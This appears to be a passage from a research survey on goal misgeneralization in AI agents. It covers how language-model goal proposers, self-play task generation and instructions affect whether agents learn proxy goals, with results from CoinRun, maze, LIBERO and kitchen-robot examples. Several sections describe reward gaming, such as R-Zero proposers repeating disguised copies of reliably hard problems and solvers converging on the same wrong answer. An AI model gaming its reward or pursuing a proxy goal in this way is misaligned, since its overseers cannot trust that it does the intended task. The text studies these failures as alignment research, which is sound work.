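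| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, from Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 61% |
| Different ideas, sorted by a language model | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, sorted by clustering | 61% | 32% |

The figures in the first row come from a sampling method meant to increase variety. High similarity is weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. But across all pairs, similarity passed 0.8 two to three times as often as it did among pairs with different ideas, so some convergence remains. Neither study compared the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

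The two groups also disagree about how the answers are distributed. Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time and saw two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new metaphors from 15 models. The river appeared in 80.5% of them and the weaver in 13.6%, followed by a long tail that included a glacier and a candle. Such a tail is useful for a goal proposer, because a system can make a rare goal more frequent.

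Much of the tail came from five models that often offered several metaphors at once. Of the 37 metaphors in the sample, 26 appeared only in answers that gave more than one. Asking a model for a list of goals might therefore produce a wider range than asking for one goal at a time, but nobody has tested this for training goals.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five other wordings of the prompt on 12 topics. The most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. This more than tripled diversity, from 13.8 to 44.8, by one measure of how many dimensions the answers' vectors occupy. But when a language model sorted the answers by idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Among the answers it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. Prompting can evidently make a model repeat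 its most common answer less often, but there is less evidence that it adds new ideas.

Part of the sameness comes from post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, through several versions of this training. Each version of the model wrote 16 answers to every prompt in 15 sets of tasks, including summaries, code and stories. The table shows how much the diversity of meaning changed, as a percentage of the original model's.

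| Version | Imitating example answers | Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons in writing first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Two other language models wrote the example answers for the Think version. The Instruct version started from the Think version after its first stage, then trained on examples from a wider range of sources and regained some of the lost diversity. This suggests that the choice of examples matters as well as the method. Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers and so was not valuable. Among correct answers alone, 38% of the loss remained on one coding task and 83% on a test of following instructions.

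Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the problem on their own, because diversity did not return when they made the Think models answer without reasoning first. They did not try rewording the prompts, so their result is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding. Training may set a low default level of diversity that a good prompt can partly raise.

One small test did involve models that propose tasks. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, had several models write 1,000 tasks each. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is

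exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i),

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the tasks, divided by the number of tasks. The score is 1 if all the tasks are identical and equals the number of tasks if they have nothing in common. DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0, GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2 scored lower. In a two-dimensional map of the tasks, the models occupied noticeably different regions. This is the best available evidence that mixing goal proposers would add variety.

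Models that mostly propose different tasks can still have the same gaps. In a kitchen, one model might mostly propose baking and another mostly washing up, while neither ever proposes moving the tray. Giving a model existing tasks to build on raised the score more than changing the model did. With a set of 175 tasks as a guide, the score rose to 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the set itself. But the new tasks also became closer in meaning to the existing ones, so they can repeat the set's gaps.

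### Rewarding a model for tasks of the right difficulty

In proposer–solver self-play, one model learns to write tasks while another learns to solve them. The experiments mostly involve maths and code rather than goals for an agent in a simulated world. R-Zero, a system for maths problems that two of the studies below build on, repeats these steps:

1. The proposer writes a batch of problems.
2. The solver answers each problem several times. Let s be the share of its answers that agree with the most common one.
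3. The proposer earns min(s, 1 − s), minus a penalty if the problem's wording resembles that of others in the batch. Training makes high-earning problems more likely.
4. The proposer then writes a new set of problems, and the solver trains on those of suitable difficulty, treating its own most common answer as correct.

The reward is highest at s = 0.5, when the solver is least certain. It doesn't depend on the subject of the problem, so a proposer that has found one reliable type of hard problem gets as much reward from repeating it as from proposing many types. Each success makes the proposer more likely to repeat that type. The penalty in step 3 does little to stop this, because it compares only wording and only within one batch. The proposer can avoid it by changing the names in a problem or by returning to a type it used in an earlier round.

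*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured these repeats by having GPT-4o compare new problems with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. Under R-Zero, the share of new problems that were equivalent to an old one rose from 71% to 84%, even though the repetition penalty was falling. A typical disguised repeat replaces a puzzle about chickens and rabbits with one about cars and wheels. The solver's average maths score rose from 42.6 to a peak of 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five.

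Dineen and colleagues found that most of the narrowing in R-Zero happened between the first and second rounds. Two common measures, word overlap and the share of problems unlike any earlier ones, stayed flat throughout, so they did not reveal the narrowing. After five rounds, a solver with 8 billion parameters scored 39.4 on average, barely above its score of 38.9 before training.

With proxy goals, this kind of reward also can't distinguish a solver that makes the same mistake every time from one that has mastered the task. In both cases the attempts agree perfectly, so s = 1 and the proposer gets no reward. If a robot always takes the cup to the left end of the counter, for example, a task with the tray on the right would look as easy as one it had mastered, and training would teach the proposer to avoid it.

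### Remedies for repetition

Li and colleagues extended R-Zero with a memory of all earlier problems. A new problem is penalised if it is too similar to any one stored problem or to the stored problems on average. The solver also trains again on some old problems so that it doesn't forget how to solve them.

To catch disguised repeats, the revised similarity measure compares programs instead of sentences. A language model turns each problem into a short program that would solve it, replacing things like apples with variables such as x, so the problems about chickens and cars produce nearly the same program.

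With both the memory and the program comparison, the share of new problems that repeated an old one fell over the rounds, but only from 59% to 53%. The maths score kept rising and reached 52.6, compared with 49.6 without the memory and 50.5 without the program comparison.

These remedies could make proxy goals harder to rule out. "Put the cup on the tray" reads the same wherever the tray is, so a memory of sentences would count the task as a repeat. Comparing programs could be worse, because a program that takes the tray's position as a variable is identical for the left and right ends of the counter. Like OMNI's filter, this comparison would not count the dull variation that exposes the proxy as new. A memory for an agent's tasks would have to store the situation as well as the skill.

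Dineen and colleagues used a simpler method. For each batch, they blocked a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's tokens (words and pieces of words), except for a few needed for formatting. Because the blocked tokens changed with each batch, the proposer could not keep reusing one template. Blocking 25% raised the Vendi score by about 15 and the larger solver's average from 39.4 to 43.8.

They also checked whether the benefit came from the problems themselves. They trained a new, smaller model on only the problems whose answers another model had confirmed. The new model scored 41.3, compared with 38.2 for one trained on confirmed problems from ordinary R-Zero.

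How well blocking tokens works depends on the size of the model. With a 4-billion-parameter model, blocking 25% of the tokens lowered the solver's average from 38.3 to 36.5, while blocking 15% raised it to 39.3. Pairing the larger proposer with the smaller solver gave 38.8, so a stronger proposer alone did not help much. Blocking tokens in this pairing made the result worse.

Blocking words can push a model away from the tasks it proposes most often, but is unlikely to give it ideas it lacks. For example, a proposer that can't write "tray" may write "platter" instead. Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the proposer already produces at least occasionally, so a goal with zero probability is never rewarded.

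### Keeping out broken tasks

A varied set of tasks is not much use if many of them are broken. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested this with a model that wrote short Python programs and learned to predict what they print. In some runs, a strict gate admitted a program to training only if it ran and printed the same thing twice, while other runs had no gate. They also varied whether the rewards used the true output or the model's own answers.

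With the gate, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71% under all three reward combinations tested. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under all four combinations tested. When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own answers, it learned within about 200 steps to give the same wrong answer almost every time. Rewards based on true outputs also failed, because the pool filled with programs whose output was ambiguous, for example because it depended on chance.

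The researchers repeated the experiment with an invented programming language in which every valid program has exactly one output. Solvers that learned from true outputs stayed close to their initial accuracy without a gate, while those that learned from agreement still got worse. The equivalent for a robot would be to reject any goal that is impossible or whose success test gives inconsistent results.

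The gate checks that tasks are valid but does not check that they are varied. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. In the run with true outputs and a gate, the model learned quickly for 160 steps while new tasks kept arriving, then more slowly from stored tasks until about step 440, when it stopped improving. Loosening the gate did not help. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside, which could also add goals that the proposer never writes.

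### Deciding what varies before the model writes

Another approach takes some of the choice away from the proposer. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained models to use software tools through self-play. Before the proposer writes a task, a program randomly picks the subject area, the type of conversation, the number of available tools and the number of calls the answer needs. The proposer has to write a task that fits, so it can't keep returning to the same subject.

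A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved its average score across five benchmarks from 24.9% to 47.8%. It reached at most 46.1% when trained on any of four existing datasets. Acikgoz and colleagues did not test the system without the specifications, so the result doesn't show how much the specifications contributed.

For the tray, the method would work well and take little effort. If a program places the tray at the left, middle or right of the counter with equal probability, the tray is away from its usual place in two thirds of the episodes, whichever goals the model tends to propose. Someone has to include the tray's position in the specification, but they don't need to guess the proxy, because the program could vary the position of every movable object. The program would still miss any kind of variation that nobody thought to list.

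Exploration can reveal some of those. In Bao, Xie and colleagues' *SkillMentor* (2026), a small model called the mentor first explores a set of simulated apps, with a penalty for returning to places that recent explorations have covered well. It then writes eight tasks based on what it found. A stronger model and the agent both attempt each task, and the mentor's reward is the difference between their scores. The mentor also writes short instructions that help the agent avoid its recurring mistakes without any change to the agent's weights.

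With these instructions, one agent's accuracy rose from 24.4% to 35.1%. It reached only 29.2% when the mentor received no reward for finding revealing tasks. Bao and colleagues did not report a separate test without exploration. In a kitchen, a mentor that had to try new things might move the tray, then write a task that starts with the tray in its new place, even if it hadn't thought of moving it beforehand.

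How a system rewards its proposer determines whether such a task would survive. The table applies the main part of each system's reward to a robot that always takes the cup to the left end of the counter.

| System | Main reward for the proposer | Tray moved to the right | Impossible task |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | min(s, 1 − s) | None | High if the robot's behaviour varies |
| Tool-R0 | Highest for success rates of 25% to 75%, none if every attempt fails | None | None |
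| Pu and colleagues | 1 minus the success rate | Maximum | Maximum, unless the gate rejects it |
| SkillMentor | Stronger model's score minus the agent's | High if the stronger model succeeds | None |

SkillMentor's reward is the closest to regret. It uses the stronger model's score in place of the best possible one, so it would stop working if the stronger model followed the same proxy.

### More diversity, same share

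Most of these studies measure diversity by comparing the texts of tasks, but α depends on the situations in which the agent practises. Consider two goal sets for the kitchen robot:

- The first has 1,000 different goals about cooking, cleaning and storage, and the tray is always at the left end of the counter. Its Vendi score is high, but α is zero for the tray proxy.
- The second has a single goal, "put the cup on the tray", and a program puts the tray in a random place each time. Its Vendi score is 1, the lowest possible, but α is large.

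Unlike the first set, the second set would rule out the tray proxy, but it would be a poor way to train a useful robot.

The average distance between goals has the same problem, because rare goals barely affect it. Suppose distances run from 0 to 1 and a designer replaces 1% of a large goal set with tasks in which the tray has moved. About 2% of pairs now include a new task, so the average distance can change by at most about 0.02. It would probably fall slightly, because the new tasks all resemble one another. A designer who chose goal sets by average distance might therefore reject the change that rules out the proxy.

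Rewording can raise some measures of variety without adding anything new. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing task, the Think model's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Comparing meanings instead of words would reveal this problem, but it would not reveal that a tray never moves, because the goals may not mention the tray's position.

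Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *AgentMercury*, argue similarly that, in office software, more tasks don't necessarily mean more varied worlds. Their system builds a simulated company with its own services, data and rules before writing tasks for it. They made 4,783 of these environments, and training in them improved a small model's score on a separate test of office work from 12.3 to 15.7. Building the world first makes it easier to count what varies, though it doesn't guarantee that the right things vary. For the kitchen, a designer could record where each object was in every episode and would immediately notice a tray that was always at the left end of the counter.

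## Have language goals reduced goal misgeneralization in experiments?

Language goals could help keep agents from learning a proxy, either by describing the intended goal more precisely than a reward does or by bringing new situations into training, such as a kitchen where the tray has moved. If precise wording were enough, gaps in the goals a language model proposes would matter much less. Most of the relevant experiments use goals that researchers wrote, and in these an instruction alone has done little to stop agents from learning proxies.

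### What an instruction adds to a reward

In the master's thesis *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces*, Starace (2023) argues for wording goals more precisely. In CoinRun, for example, a reward at the end of the level fits both "collect the coin" and "run to the right", but a sentence can distinguish them. Starace expects that turning an intended task into a reward loses more information than turning it into a sentence, because a reward is a single number, while a sentence combines many parts. The thesis's code builds on BabyAI, the grid world that OMNI also used, and its demonstrations show agents following instructions such as "go to the key".

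The thesis also defines goal misgeneralization for an agent that receives its goal as an input. Let M_a be the agent's success at task a, and let E_a be the average when the agent has been told to do a. In a new setting, the agent has misgeneralized if there is some other task b for which

E_a[M_b] > E_a[M_a].

A robot told to put the cup on the tray meets this definition if it puts the cup at the left end of the counter more often than on the tray. Checking this requires a test in which the tray is not at the left end of the counter, and a score for each task.

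Precise wording can reduce goal misgeneralization only if the agent knows what the words mean. If an agent is trained on the word "coin" only in levels where the coin is at the far right, it could learn that the word means "the far right". Some of the meaning therefore has to come from outside the agent's own training, for example from a pretrained model.

Instructions also omit details. Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, built a simple environment in which the agent's goal input could specify some goals but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often could not explain an agent's choice among them. They suggest that subtle features of the environment act as a hidden instruction. If a robot told to "fetch something red" sees a red cup and a red plate, the lighting might determine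 which one it fetches. A goal proposer that never mentions some distinction likewise leaves it to chance.

### Instructions that agents ignore

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2023) repeated the coin experiment with an instruction. In *Guide Your Agent with Adaptive Multimodal Rewards*, they trained agents to imitate recorded expert play in three of Langosco and colleagues' environments, each with one fixed sentence as its goal.

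| Environment | Instruction | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | "The goal is to collect the coin." | Coin always at the far right | Coin in a random place |
| Maze I | "Navigate a maze to collect the yellow cheese." | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place |
| Maze II | "Navigate a maze to collect the line." | Line always yellow | A red line and a yellow gem |

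The baseline, InstructRL, feeds the images and the sentence through a pretrained network and learns to predict the expert's actions. When the coin was moved, InstructRL often failed to collect it. This is expected, since the sentence was the same in every recording of a game and the coin was always at the end of the level in the recordings.

Training on many different instructions doesn't necessarily solve this. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three robot policies fine-tuned on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They kept LIBERO's scenes but wrote 50 new tasks for them, such as picking up an object that had only been part of the background. They scored each policy on both the new task and the task it had practised in that scene.

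| Policy | Completed the instructed task | Completed the practised task instead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% |

All three policies misgeneralized by Starace's definition. Some of the failures on the new tasks came from a lack of skill, since 15 of the tasks involved objects absent from fine-tuning. But the policies were also biased toward the usual object. In one group of 15 tasks, removing that object from the scene raised average success at the instructed task from 20% to 40%.

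OpenVLA-OFT was the worst of the three policies at following instructions, but it completed the most original LIBERO tasks when given none, at 69.1% compared with 51.7% for π0.5 and 18.5% for π0. Three policies are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with the idea that an agent is less likely to learn to use instructions when it can identify the task from the scene.

Fang and colleagues could partly correct this without retraining the policies. At each step, they computed one action with the instruction (a_told) and one from a policy that sees only the scene (a_scene), then exaggerated the difference:

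a = a_scene + ω(a_told − a_scene).

Setting ω above 1 gives the instruction more influence than it would normally have on the policy. With a separate network trained to supply a_scene, π0.5 completed 21.7% of the instructed tasks, up from 13.2%, and completed the practised task in 36.2% of attempts, down from 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT improved only from 0.4% to 2.1% on the instructed tasks.

This method can only amplify an influence that already exists. If a robot goes to the left end of the counter with or without the instruction "put the cup on the tray", the method has no difference to amplify.

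### Comparing every image with the instruction

Kim and colleagues had more success when they stopped feeding the sentence to the policy. Their method uses CLIP, the model that DIAL used for labelling, to measure how well each image matches the instruction:

1. For every image o_t in a recording, CLIP computes its similarity r_t to the instruction.
2. A program adds up the similarity still to come, R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T, where T is the last step.
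3. The policy learns to predict the expert's action from the recent images and R_t.
4. In a new level, the researchers set a target for the total similarity, and the program updates it after every step using what CLIP measured.

The agent therefore gets an ongoing signal of how well its view matches the goal. CLIP learned what coins and cheese look like from internet images, in which they are not always on the right.

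Kim and colleagues report that this method beat InstructRL in the test versions of all three games, though the two did about equally well in training. Fine-tuning CLIP on the recordings improved the results further. They also ran two harder tests with new instructions. Each score is a percentage of the success rate of an expert trained in the test environment.

| Test | InstructRL | With CLIP similarity | With fine-tuned CLIP |
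|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun with a blue gem instead of the coin, in a random place | 64.0% | 77.1% | 79.1% |
| Maze with a red diagonal line, a red straight line and a yellow gem | 21.2% | 33.3% | 38.4% |

These gains are real, but they don't clearly show that the agents' goals changed. In CoinRun, an agent that only runs to the right often touches the object on its way, so InstructRL's 64% doesn't necessarily mean it usually looked for the gem. In the maze, where the task was to reach the red diagonal line, a competent agent that picked one of the three objects at random would be right about a third of the time, close to the new method's result. InstructRL did worse than random choice, perhaps because it preferred yellow objects.

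None of the training recordings contained a distinguishing situation, so α was zero for all three planted proxies. The improvement doesn't contradict Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem, which doesn't specify which near-optimal policy a network will learn. CLIP supplied knowledge that the recordings lacked, which apparently made the intended goal easier to learn.

Language may not have been essential to this result. Kim and colleagues ran both methods with a picture of the goal in place of the sentence. The agent that received a running similarity to the picture beat the agent that received the picture as an ordinary input in all three games, and did about as well as the one with a sentence. The benefit seems to have come from the continual comparison with the goal, whether the goal was a sentence or a picture.

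Fine-tuning CLIP could have built the proxy into the reward signal, although this did not happen here. One of the two training objectives makes the similarity rise smoothly as a recording approaches its end. In the CoinRun recordings, the expert approaches the coin and the end of the level at the same time, so CLIP could have learned to score progress towards the end of the level instead of the coin. The second objective, predicting the expert's action from two successive images, should make CLIP ignore irrelevant backgrounds, but it wouldn't correct this mistake.

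The researchers also compared the agents' internal states during the last ten steps of successful and failed runs in the same CoinRun level. They matched each step to the most similar internal state in the other run, then matched that state back to the first run. If an agent represents success and failure differently, few steps should match back to themselves. With InstructRL, 35% of steps did, compared with 6% for the agent with fine-tuned CLIP. Part of that gap is expected, because the second agent receives the similarity total as an input, and that total should differ between success and failure.

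In a last experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cup. The cup was always on one side of a line in the 100 training demonstrations and on the other side in the test. Success in the test rose from 20.4% to 50.9% with fine-tuned CLIP, while unmodified CLIP did about as well as an agent with no instruction. This is weaker evidence about goals than the games are, because a robot that misses a cup in a new place may be unable to reach it accurately.

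### Asking GPT-4 what could go wrong

Language models can also look for the proxy directly. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this with a mouse that learns to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always within a patch in the upper right corner, which ranged from size 1 (a fixed position) to size 10. Their method has six steps:

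1. The mouse trains with the ordinary reward for two thirds of its 75 million steps.
2. GPT-4 Turbo receives a description of the task and recordings of the mouse's behaviour, 300 in all, with the mazes written out as text. It explains how the training could fail to teach the right goal and suggests changes.
3. The researchers build mazes that follow its suggestion, with the cheese anywhere, and record 158 attempts by the mouse.
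4. GPT-4 compares pairs of these attempts and chooses the better one. It sees each of the 1,800 pairs in both orders, because it tends to favour whichever attempt comes second.
5. A small network learns a reward function R̂ that predicts GPT-4's choices.
6. The mouse finishes its training in the original mazes, with the reward λR̂ + (1 − λ)R, where R is the ordinary reward. In the main version λ is 1, so only GPT-4's preferences count.

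In step 5, the network gives each attempt a total score, S_1 or S_2, by adding up R̂ over its steps. The predicted probability that GPT-4 prefers attempt 1 is

exp(S_1) / (exp(S_1) + exp(S_2)).

GPT-4 pointed out in 80% of queries that the mouse could not tell the cheese from its location. In the final test, with the cheese anywhere in the maze, the new reward helped at seven of the ten patch sizes, most at size 4, and made no difference at sizes 1, 8 and 10. The comparison appears to rest on one mouse of each kind per patch size, and the gain at size 9, between two sizes with no gain, suggests some noise.

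The failure at size 1 is the most informative result. The last third of training took place in mazes with the cheese always in the same spot, where a mouse that runs to the corner also reaches the cheese. Any reward function that correctly favours reaching the cheese will reward this mouse. GPT-4 had identified the proxy and the researchers had turned its judgments into a reward, but the mouse never trained in a maze where running to the corner meant missing the cheese. At larger sizes, the cheese was sometimes far enough from the corner for the new reward to penalize the habit. At the largest sizes, the mouse already learned most of what it needed from the ordinary reward.

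Nait El Barj and Sautory acknowledge that they could have continued training in the mazes GPT-4 suggested, but they wanted a method for cases where the training environment can't be changed or the new situations have no reward function. They therefore used GPT-4's proposal to build a reward and left the goal set unchanged. Training in the proposed mazes would have tested much more directly whether proposals can remove a proxy, and placing the cheese randomly would probably have removed it.

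### Why the model has to recognise the proxy

Everything after step 2 depends on GPT-4 identifying the right weakness. If it had suggested varying the colour of the walls, the new mazes would still have had cheese in the corner, and the mouse would have reached it in nearly every recording. GPT-4's preferences would then not have penalized running to the corner, and neither would the reward.

The 80% figure is weak evidence about less familiar proxies. Langosco and colleagues had described this one in 2021, so GPT-4's training data may have included their description. The researchers also asked GPT-4 specifically how the agent might fail to generalize its goal. They knew which proxy they had planted, so they set aside the other possible flaws GPT-4 listed. Someone who didn't know would have had to test every suggestion or guess.

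Recognising a proxy was still easier for GPT-4 than avoiding it. GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes, and none of those it solved needed more than three moves. But it correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese for 77% of recorded paths, well above chance on a set where half of them did. Even so, a judge with a 23% error rate on both kinds of path would cut the penalty for following a proxy almost in half. When the learned reward function clearly preferred one attempt, GPT-4 agreed at least 95% of the time, but the function missed nearly half of GPT-4's clear preferences. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4, including its mistaken judgments.

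Newer models would presumably do better at both jobs. It is less clear whether they can name a proxy that nobody has written about when the environment has thousands of regularities, most of them harmless. An experiment could test this by planting an unusual proxy and asking the model to rank the likely proxies without any hint.

### The closest test of proposed goals

CAST, by Glossop and colleagues, comes closest to testing goals proposed by a model against a planted alternative. The method produced 500,000 alternative instructions with matching actions for 60,000 recordings of a robot arm. For example, if the robot had put corn in a pot and a plate was also in view, Gemini might propose "put the corn on the plate".

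The researchers then tested six tasks, ten times each, with and without other objects on the table. Without them, the scene made the task obvious, and the new policy did about as well as one trained on the original data, with 35 successes to 32. With other objects present, the new policy succeeded 32 times and the original one 19 times. (The paper gives a total of 35 for the new policy in this test, but its results for the six tasks add up to 32.)

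The original policy succeeded eight times out of ten when told to put a mushroom on a plate, but never when told to put it in a pot or on a cloth. That would fit a habit of using the plate, although Glossop and colleagues describe the policy as wavering between options. The new policy succeeded eight times with the pot but only four times with the plate, so learning to follow other instructions may have made it less reliable at following the plate instruction.

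Both policies received instructions in words, so language alone can't explain the difference. Gemini added coverage, which weakened the tendency to ignore the instruction. CAST adds no new images, so the test provides no evidence about proxies based on location.

Comparing the studies by who chose the goals helps to separate the effect of language from the effect of coverage:

| Study | Who chose the goals | Distinguishing situations in training | Effect on the proxy |
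|---|---|---|---|
| Dorn and colleagues | Researchers | Some goals left open by the input | Agents pursued a mixture |
| Kim and colleagues, sentence as input | Researchers | None | Often remained |
| Kim and colleagues, similarity to the sentence | Researchers | None | Weakened |
| Fang and colleagues, ordinary policies | People who built the dataset | Few in the tested scenes | Mostly remained |
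| Nait El Barj and Sautory | Researchers, with GPT-4 suggesting mazes for the reward model | None at patch size 1, more at larger sizes | Remained at size 1, weakened at most larger sizes |
| Glossop and colleagues | People who built the dataset, then Gemini | Added by Gemini for ignoring the instruction, none for location | Weakened for ignoring the instruction, untested for location |

Only CAST trained its policy on goals that a model had proposed, and it used imitation learning. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained an agent by reinforcement learning on goals from a language model and then tested it where the intended goal and a planted proxy lead to different behaviour. Gains on new instructions, such as DIAL's, don't substitute for this test, because the evaluations measure whether the robot succeeded but not which goal it pursued when it failed.

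The missing experiment would not be hard to run. A designer could plant a proxy in a simulated kitchen, for instance by starting every episode with the tray at the left end of the counter, and let a model propose goals without telling it about the tray. One agent would train on those goals, and another on an equal number that a program picks at random from all the goals possible in the kitchen. The designer could measure coverage by counting how often each set moves the tray, then test both agents with the tray elsewhere to see whether that coverage was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

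The test should score the proxy as well as the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did this in their mazes, but didn't use the proxy score in training. Agents that earned less from the intended goal earned more from the proxy, which is good evidence that they were competent but had learned the wrong goal. The designer should also test the agent in ordinary kitchens. In Keys and Chests, agents trained only on distinguishing levels, which had many keys and few chests, no longer did well in the usual levels, where keys were scarce.
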